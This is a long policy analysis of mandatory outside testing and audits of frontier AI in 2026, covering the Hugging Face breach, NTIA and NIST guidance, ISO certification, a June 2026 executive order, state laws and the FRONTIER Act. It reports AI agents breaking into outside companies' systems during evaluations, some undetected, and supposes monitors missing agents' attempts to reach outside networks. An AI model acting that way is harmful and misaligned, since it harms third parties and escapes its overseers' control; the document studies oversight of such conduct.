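Before July 2026, much of the argument for mandatory testing was about what customers might do with a released model. That month, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. This was a clear example of harm to an outsider, because Hugging Face had not agreed to bear that risk. According to Freedman and Hadfield, the models involved included one that was already public and another still in testing. A legal duty to test that began at release would have come too late for the model still in testing.

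Freedman and Hadfield also pointed out that the public learned of the incident because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, undetected. No independent body was responsible for finding such incidents or making companies disclose them. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that policymakers did not know how many more had gone unreported. As a result, the debate gave much more attention to developers' internal use of models and their duty to report accidents.

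Congress reacted quickly. By 23 July, House members had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On the same day, Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of frontier developers. In September, senators from both parties separately demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley, who chaired the hearing that followed, said OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined an invitation to it.

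On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-access law. It asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, but not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

The incident sped up a movement that had already begun. Illinois legislators had passed their audit law before it, and the FRONTIER Act came from a broader draft that had been circulating since June. It is also uncertain whether mandatory outside testing would have prevented the breach. An annual audit of a safety framework could easily have missed it, while continuous outside scrutiny of OpenAI's monitoring might have caught it sooner. The incident is better evidence for duties to monitor internal agents and report accidents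 than for a test just before release.

### Why developers have asked for mandates

Anthropic has supported compulsory testing for several years. In a comment to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that was studying how to hold AI companies to account, it recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) argued that the industry needed an effective system of outside tests. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic also supported the Illinois act, and its head of state government relations praised the law's "enforceable accountability".

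OpenAI's position has moved further. It originally opposed SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, but later pushed to toughen it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It had also supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Lehane later called supporting the whole bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never backed the liability protection. OpenAI went on to endorse the Illinois audit law.

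In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI said that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and asked Congress for mandatory rules. It also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had breached during development or testing, a proposal plainly relevant to Hugging Face. Lehane attributed the company's change of mind on some state bills to a recent jump in capabilities. Six days later, he backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

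If these companies are sincere, they support mandatory testing because they see the danger up close and can't afford to be careful alone. This is consistent with wanting profits, since both developers in the two-developer example earn more when the law makes both of them test. Anthropic made its recommendation to NTIA well before the 2026 incidents, so its support, at least, was not a response to bad publicity.

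Companies may also ask for a law out of self-interest. A developer that already pays for outside tests gains when its rivals must pay too. A single federal law could replace stricter or more varied state laws. A company that writes the first complete proposal can choose which duties legislators discuss. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants it "in a particular way". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described Lehane's campaign in the states as an effort to pass laws that the industry "can live with". Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

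The details of the proposals are better evidence than the speeches. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws, let developers help design the measurements, and allow them to release a model despite a bad evaluation. All of these would suit OpenAI. But the blueprint also rejects blanket protection from liability and asks for annual audits. OpenAI wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, whereas a company whose main aim was to burden start-ups would have asked for wider coverage. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by its endorsement of mandatory audits in Illinois.

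The power to block releases that Anthropic requested would hurt Anthropic if a regulator used it against the company, so pure self-interest is a less likely explanation for the request. It might still hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a rival with a smaller safety team. The companies also do not speak for the whole industry. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audits. New York dropped a similar requirement from its own law after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

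A company may support a bill for sincere or self-serving reasons. Legislators can ask which provisions the company wants to remove, and judge the bill without having to separate those motives. A developer that accepts an audit of whether it keeps its promises, but resists outside judgement of whether those promises are adequate, supports a duty that it can largely define for itself.

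## How official audit guidance has treated outside testing

Governments that have not made outside testing compulsory have often published guidance about it. An agency can issue guidance without a vote in the legislature and revise it faster than a statute, which helps in a field where testers change their methods every few months. But guidance does not bind anyone by itself, so a developer may ignore it, and the agency that wrote it usually cannot intervene.

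Guidance gains force when contracts, courts or statutes refer to it. If an agency advises developers to have an outsider test each model before release, a hospital can require that test in its contract with a developer. After an accident, a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care can ask why it ignored the advice. A legislature can also name the guidance in a statute. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework. The law names one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency.

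The wording of guidance matters even when nobody has to follow it, because laws and contracts can borrow it. If an agency treats an internal check as equal to an outside one, those laws and contracts will probably do the same.

### How commenters divided before NTIA

The fullest American discussion of compulsory audits came from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked the public how to hold AI companies to account and received more than 1,400 comments. It published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024.

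NTIA sorted the comments into "many" that wanted mandatory accountability, "others" that thought voluntary commitments were enough, and "plenty" in between. The first group included the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, and GovAI, a research group that wanted developers of foundation models to undergo third-party audits of the model and the company's governance, before and after deployment. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred voluntary measures. OpenAI also preferred them, at least for pre-deployment testing, but three years later it asked Congress for binding rules on several subjects, including that testing.

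Several commenters took positions that do not fit on a scale from voluntary to mandatory testing. The Business Software Alliance wanted the law to require impact assessments for high-risk systems, but would let companies carry them out themselves. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, recommended that companies disclose any third-party assurance or state that they had none, which would make disclosure compulsory but leave the audit optional. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, three advocacy groups, distrusted voluntary schemes but also opposed relying mainly on audits. They argued that reviews by a company's own staff or contractors tend to strengthen the largest firms, burden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

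These comments show which arguments people made, but not how common each view was. People who answer a government consultation usually have something to gain or lose, and a comment from a trade association with hundreds of members is counted once.

### What NTIA said about required evaluations

NTIA favoured a mix of internal and independent evaluations. It expected some companies to do these voluntarily, but thought that legal requirements might also be necessary. In its chapter *Required Evaluations* (2024), it reasoned that requiring independent evaluation, "where warranted", would provide a check on false claims and risky systems and encourage better evaluation. One commenter had argued more strongly that the market, if it affected audits at all, would probably reward lax ones.

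The agency accepted that audit standards were scarce and that costs would burden small businesses most. The Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". A group working on certification replied that this was small compared with the cost of developing a system.

NTIA collected four ways to reduce the cost of audits. A standards board could develop audit standards once so that each industry doesn't have to repeat the work. Auditors could reuse records companies already keep for internal checks. Government or industry bodies could help firms comply. Companies could adopt "structured transparency", which lets auditors ask specific questions about data without receiving the data itself. For example, an auditor might ask how many documents in a training set describe dangerous viruses and receive only the number.

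This last method protects trade secrets and private data, and it saves money. But an auditor who can only submit queries learns little about problems nobody thought to ask about, and must trust that the company ran each query properly. The method is much better for checking a specific claim than for finding unexpected dangers.

### The recommendation on high-risk systems

NTIA recommended that federal agencies use their existing powers, or seek new ones, to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI models and systems "as needed". It counted a system as high-risk if it could seriously harm people's rights or safety in the setting where people use it. Under this approach, a model might face an audit if it screened patients but would not if it suggested films.

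The agency doubted that every high-risk system could be audited yet, because the auditing profession was immature, but it also thought that requiring audits would help the profession mature. It did not settle when to require audits right away and when to wait for the profession to develop. The phrase "as needed" left that choice to each agency, with no threshold or date. Illinois legislators later faced the same difficulty and passed a requirement in 2026 with audits starting in 2028.

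Other recommendations would have increased the supply of auditors. NTIA wanted the government to write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, pay for people and tools to do independent evaluations, and require sound assurance practices from its own suppliers. It also proposed a national registry of high-risk deployments and a database of incidents.

Little of this became binding on developers. The day after the report appeared, the White House budget office told federal agencies to get an independent evaluation of AI that affected rights or safety before using it. The reviewer could work for the same agency but could not have helped develop the system. A replacement memo in April 2025 kept a similar internal check. Both memos concerned AI that the government uses, so the reviewer is closer to a careful customer than to a third party.

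President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation did not cancel NTIA's report, which had no legal force, but the officials who might have acted on it now worked for an administration that wanted fewer rules. The federal government did not go on to create a general duty to audit high-risk AI.

### Four governments' frameworks

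Other official bodies had been writing more practical advice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in June 2021. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022, and in 2025 ran a pilot that paired companies with specialist testers. The British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025.

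| Guidance | Who examines | Against what | Qualifications | Status of outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO framework | Government auditors and third-party assessors | Questions and audit procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring | None specific to AI; government auditors follow GAO's general rules on competence and independence | Assumed, but the framework creates no duty |
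| NIST framework | The organisation itself, with outsiders if it wishes | Outcomes that each organisation adapts to its own risks | No licence or certificate | Advised, as one of two options |
| UK roadmap | Private assurance firms | No standard of its own | A code of ethics and a skills framework, both still to be written when it appeared | Encouraged, with public money for new methods |
| Singapore's AI Verify and pilot | The company itself; outside testers in the pilot | Eleven principles; in the pilot, tests designed for each application | No general licence for testers | Encouraged by matching companies with testers |

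GAO's version is the closest to an auditor's manual. Under performance, for instance, an auditor asks whether an agency has defined measures for each component and for the whole system, then checks the records to see whether it used them. GAO already has legal powers to obtain federal agencies' records, so an agency can't decline when GAO staff use the framework on it, although a private developer can. The framework dates from before ChatGPT and was written for systems with a defined job, such as sorting benefit claims. It gives an auditor little help in finding out whether a general-purpose model could assist with a cyberattack.

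NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST advises regular assessment by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore follow the advice by using an engineer from another team. That engineer may well catch mistakes, but still depends on the company for salary and promotion. NIST also sets no pass mark, so a company cannot strictly comply with the framework, and a contract that requires compliance has to define what that means.

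The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave priority to evaluations and national security assessments, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. But the plan specifically instructed NIST to revise its guidance by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those edits would affect which harms organisations are prompted to consider, but would not strengthen the advice on independent assessors.

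British officials focused on the quality of AI assurance firms, which customers had no reliable way to judge. The government had counted 524 such firms in Britain in 2024. In their roadmap, officials considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance methods, and accrediting firms. They favoured starting with professionals, because accrediting firms requires a settled standard, and few existed for AI assurance. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, then work on skills and on the information that assessors need from companies. An £11 million fund would support new assurance methods.

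The roadmap's order of work is sensible if the main obstacle is that buyers can't judge assessors. It does much less when a developer doesn't want an assessor at all, because it gave nobody a right of access, and even a qualified professional with a strict code of ethics cannot test a model that its owner refuses to share. UK AISI's tests of frontier models depend on separate agreements with developers.

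Singapore's pilot produced more evidence about testing itself. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, including a hospital and a bank, with 16 testing firms. The testers often had to build new test data for each application, because standard benchmarks did not reflect what could go wrong in it. They also learned more by examining the steps inside an application than by looking only at its final answers. The organisations volunteered, and the work concerned applications built on models, so the pilot offers little evidence of how a reluctant frontier developer would behave. It does suggest that a single national test for all AI products would miss many ordinary failures.

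### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies that want a credential to show customers often use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. To meet the standard, a company must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, carry out internal audits and correct the faults it finds. The standard is voluntary, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it.

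The certifier first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter checks in between. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and for how certifiers plan and carry out audits. Certifiers must also follow the general impartiality rules for bodies that certify management systems, which forbid them from selling consultancy on those systems. Of all the voluntary documents discussed here, these two standards specify most clearly who may audit and against what requirements.

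Neither standard requires the certifier to test a model. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a team to test every release for hacking ability and a senior manager to sign the result. If the auditor picks three releases and finds a signed report for each, the developer meets that requirement. But the test might consist of twenty easy questions, and the model might still be able to hack into a bank. The auditor may question a plainly useless test, but has no duty to design or run a better one. The certificate also covers only the activities the company chose to include.

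Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the assurance firm run by Desai, who later criticised the White House accord as vague. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation during evaluations. The incidents show why a customer should not take such a certificate to mean that the models are safe. They don't prove that the certificate was wrong, because the standard expects a company to have a way of finding and correcting its faults, and a well-managed company can still have serious ones.

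The certificate still has some value for outside testing. Good records of a company's tests and decisions make an in-depth audit much cheaper, and without any records the company can't prove that it followed its own safety framework.

### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government turned back to testing models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. CAISI already had agreements to test several developers' models, but the White House now planned a larger role for the security agencies. It invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an executive order in late May, then called it off after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order that was later signed as nearly identical to the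 shelved one, except that the period for government review fell from up to 90 days to up to 30.

The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and the voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can also ask whether its model is covered and help choose the trusted partners that receive it next.

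Under the executive order, the government is the assessor and the evaluation standard is secret. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, point out that developers will have limited knowledge of the threshold that attracts federal interest. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. But the order also leaves out what should happen if a model does badly, including any required repair or second test. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

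Government testers with classified knowledge may work faster than most, but cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 makes it harder to repeat a test or check whether a fix worked.

The order's denial of any licensing power applies only to "this section" of the order, so it leaves untouched whatever powers the government has under other laws. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licence through the order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, however, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, so Congress could later attach a duty to it.

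The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, while officials keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

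### How voluntary the review has been

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls removed the models from public access altogether. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

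The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and political opponent of the administration, concludes that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". People with very different politics agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used similar words.

OpenAI's own statement is strong evidence that a government request can delay a release even when no law requires the company to agree. The evidence that the framework itself works as a licence is weaker, because officials did not finish it until August, after both episodes, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under its separate export powers. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. The two cases show that a developer deciding whether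 to accept a review must consider what else the government could do to it.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials completed it. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) described the main terms of the unpublished text, based on people briefed at the White House. The framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either of these last two conditions. During a review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.

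Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will use, but it is too late to catch harm during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

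Excluding open models leaves out some capable systems. An industry adviser told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese models. The scheme's main incentive is the government's goodwill, which matters little to Chinese companies.

Secrecy may also discourage American companies from taking part. Officials showed the final text at a meeting but did not let anyone photograph it, so even participants had to rely partly on memory. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Guidance normally spreads because customers, courts and insurers can read it and ask whether a company followed it. They cannot do that with this document, which was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many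 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The White House accord of 29 September took a more open approach, though it is a pledge by companies, not part of the order. The two-page document calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the signatories accepted it might eventually make sense to make these measures law.

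On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies set the first dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

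The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have to settle what those auditors will check. Appointing auditors early could help if they push for demanding standards. But the companies write the standards, and can still decide how demanding to make them after hiring an auditor.

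## What the laws and bills that compel testing require

The White House accord lets companies decide what their auditors will check. A law can specify the checks in advance, but Illinois is the only American state that has done so for frontier developers, and its audits do not start until 2028. California and New York passed similar laws that do not require audits. Bills in Congress and the Massachusetts legislature would go further than the Illinois law but have not passed. The European Union's AI Act already binds developers, but only the voluntary code that accompanies it calls for outside evaluators.

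Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three state laws. The table's entries for the federal bill follow the version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dated 22 July, the day before its introduction. The computing thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Regime | Who is covered | What an outsider examines | Access | Publication | Maximum penalty | Start |
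|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance with the act, every year | All materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 (law) | Same | Nothing required | None required | Developer's own framework and model reports | $1 million | 1 January 2026 |
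| New York RAISE Act (law) | Same | Nothing required | None required | Developer's own framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Compliance with the developer's own framework, every year | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
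| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | As above, but revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, at least every six months | Same | Same | Same | One year after the government licenses the first IVO able to take clients |
| Massachusetts Senate provision (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance every year; the models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days | All materials reasonably necessary and the most capable models | Evaluator publishes its own report within 30 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2027 |
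| EU AI Act (law) and code (voluntary) | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Under the code, the model's systemic risks, with exceptions | Enough to evaluate the model properly | Summaries where needed | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

### An audit of compliance in Illinois

Under SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to examine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The auditor reports any material departure, explains it and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their job.

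Suppose a developer's safety framework allows it to release any model that completes fewer than 30% of a set of biology tasks, and its newest model completes 25%. The act requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor checks whether staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed the release procedure. If they did, the developer passes. The auditor does not have to consider whether 30% is too high or whether a more skilled tester could have got a higher score from the model.

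The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. These rules make theft harder, but they would also slow down an auditor who had to compare thousands of test records.

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins in 2028.

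The Illinois duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors would have little history of compliance to examine. But most developers big enough to face the audit already have a framework under California's law, which should make the first audits more useful.

### Laws without audits in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins point out that developers write this commitment themselves and have no duty to hire anyone. A developer must also disclose the extent to which third parties helped assess a new model, but it can lawfully answer that none did.

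Even so, these laws give more force to voluntary promises. A developer that promises outside testing in its framework has to keep the promise until it changes the framework, and it must publish a reason for any material change.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis (2025). New York also dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois legislators kept theirs.

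The laws are otherwise similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The two law firms disagree about some details of New York's law. Levi and colleagues write that it covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Latham & Watkins treat New York's definitions as essentially the same as those of the other two states, where the threshold is 50.

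Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. In Illinois, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they hacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach as a loss of control. OpenAI might still have had to report the breach under a separate rule about models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident.

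### The federal bill's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license IVOs. Large developers would face a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

In the biology example, the compliance auditor would again accept the score of 25%. The IVO would ask whether 30% is a safe limit, whether the test can detect the danger and whether the safeguards would hold if the test had missed something. The bill also extends the IVO's work to models that a developer uses only internally, so it would have covered OpenAI's agents before any customer used them.

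An IVO also has a stronger right to information than a compliance auditor. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access.

The federal bill's thresholds partly close a gap in the Illinois law, which exempts rich start-ups with few sales. A company that had spent $1.5 billion on AI development in three years and earned $60 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law. A company that had spent $12 billion and earned $2 billion would need a compliance audit but no IVO, although its models might be as dangerous as those of a larger rival. A laboratory that sold nothing would need neither, however much it spent.

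The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. This is a weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a model trained below the threshold became capable of catastrophic harm, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### One adverse finding, step by step

Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer's monitoring system misses one in five attempts by internal agents to reach outside networks. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot revise the findings before officials see them.

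The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the fault. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If an official thinks the developer has redacted too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check whether the fault has been fixed.

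New evidence can start a faster procedure. If the IVO learns that a finding of adequate safety no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to judge the response. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report.

The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the repair. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for misrepresenting what it has done, but it could truthfully describe a weak plan and carry it out. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the procedure would depend on those rules. The public might also learn about the fault without learning that the IVO considered the repair inadequate, because the developer must publish the first report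 but need only send the later opinion to the government.

If the IVO decides that the fault poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, including its development or internal use. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can act without notice if the danger is too urgent to wait.

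Suppose the Secretary serves such an order on 1 June. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide. The order lapses by 16 July unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

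A developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but until a final order exists, it can challenge the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. This gives one official considerable power, since a mistaken order could stop a company's main product for six weeks before a judge looked at it. But a court hearing before every stop would be of little use if a model was already attacking other systems. The time limits and the duty to notify Congress within three days are reasonable protections, though they do not compensate a company for lost sales.

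### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's judgement depends on whether safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." Under the bill, they do if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model will produce $20 billion of benefits in a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, fifty times its cost, but the definition would not require the developer to adopt it because the model already passes.

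A second model has a smaller chance of causing the same catastrophe, 0.6%, but it fails because its expected harm of $6 billion exceeds its $5 billion of benefits. The definition would therefore permit the more dangerous model and reject the safer one. This may be defensible if the benefits are real and widely shared, but it is harder to defend if they go mostly to the developer and its customers while other people bear the risk.

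The definition also applies to each model separately. If five developers each released a model with an independent 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 4.9%. Each IVO could correctly approve its own client even if nobody had assessed whether the combined risk was acceptable.

Measuring the benefits would also be difficult. A model's benefits depend on what people would otherwise have used, so if a rival's model is almost as good, releasing a new one adds only the difference. The developer has the best information about future uses but also a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. IVOs would need economists as well as safety researchers, and they would still have little evidence for estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

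There is a good argument for considering benefits, because a fixed limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, could block a model likely to save far more lives than it endangered. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trial results, and the patients who risk a medicine's side effects are mostly the ones who might benefit from it.

Congress could keep the comparison and add a duty to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents. It could also set a limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are. Without such additions, a very profitable model could pass the adequacy assessment with safeguards that most experts would consider poor.

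### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. It would almost certainly block the Illinois audit requirement. California's law was already in force when the bill appeared, so lawyers could argue over whether its obligations are "new". States could still apply general laws, protect children from AI systems and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

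The bill sets no delay for displacing state rules, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The IVO duty would start even later. If courts read "new" broadly, the state rules could stop applying up to a year before the main federal duties began. Khan warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the emergency procedure. A developer facing controls like those the Commerce Department placed on Anthropic's models in June could sue if officials had cited that risk to justify the controls. The clause might not help if officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

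Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which became H.R. 9925. It was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pressed for the committee to consider it that month and to add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

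Competing proposals include the "kill switch" bill that followed the Hugging Face breach and the broader Great American AI Act, from which the sponsors took the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia reported. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Republicans and Democrats have both shown interest in oversight, but they have not settled on one bill.

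### Tests of the models themselves in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate has approved a requirement that outsiders evaluate frontier models and audit their developers. The original bill, *Senate No. 3178*, was an economic development bill with a frontier AI chapter resembling California's law. An amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the outside examinations.

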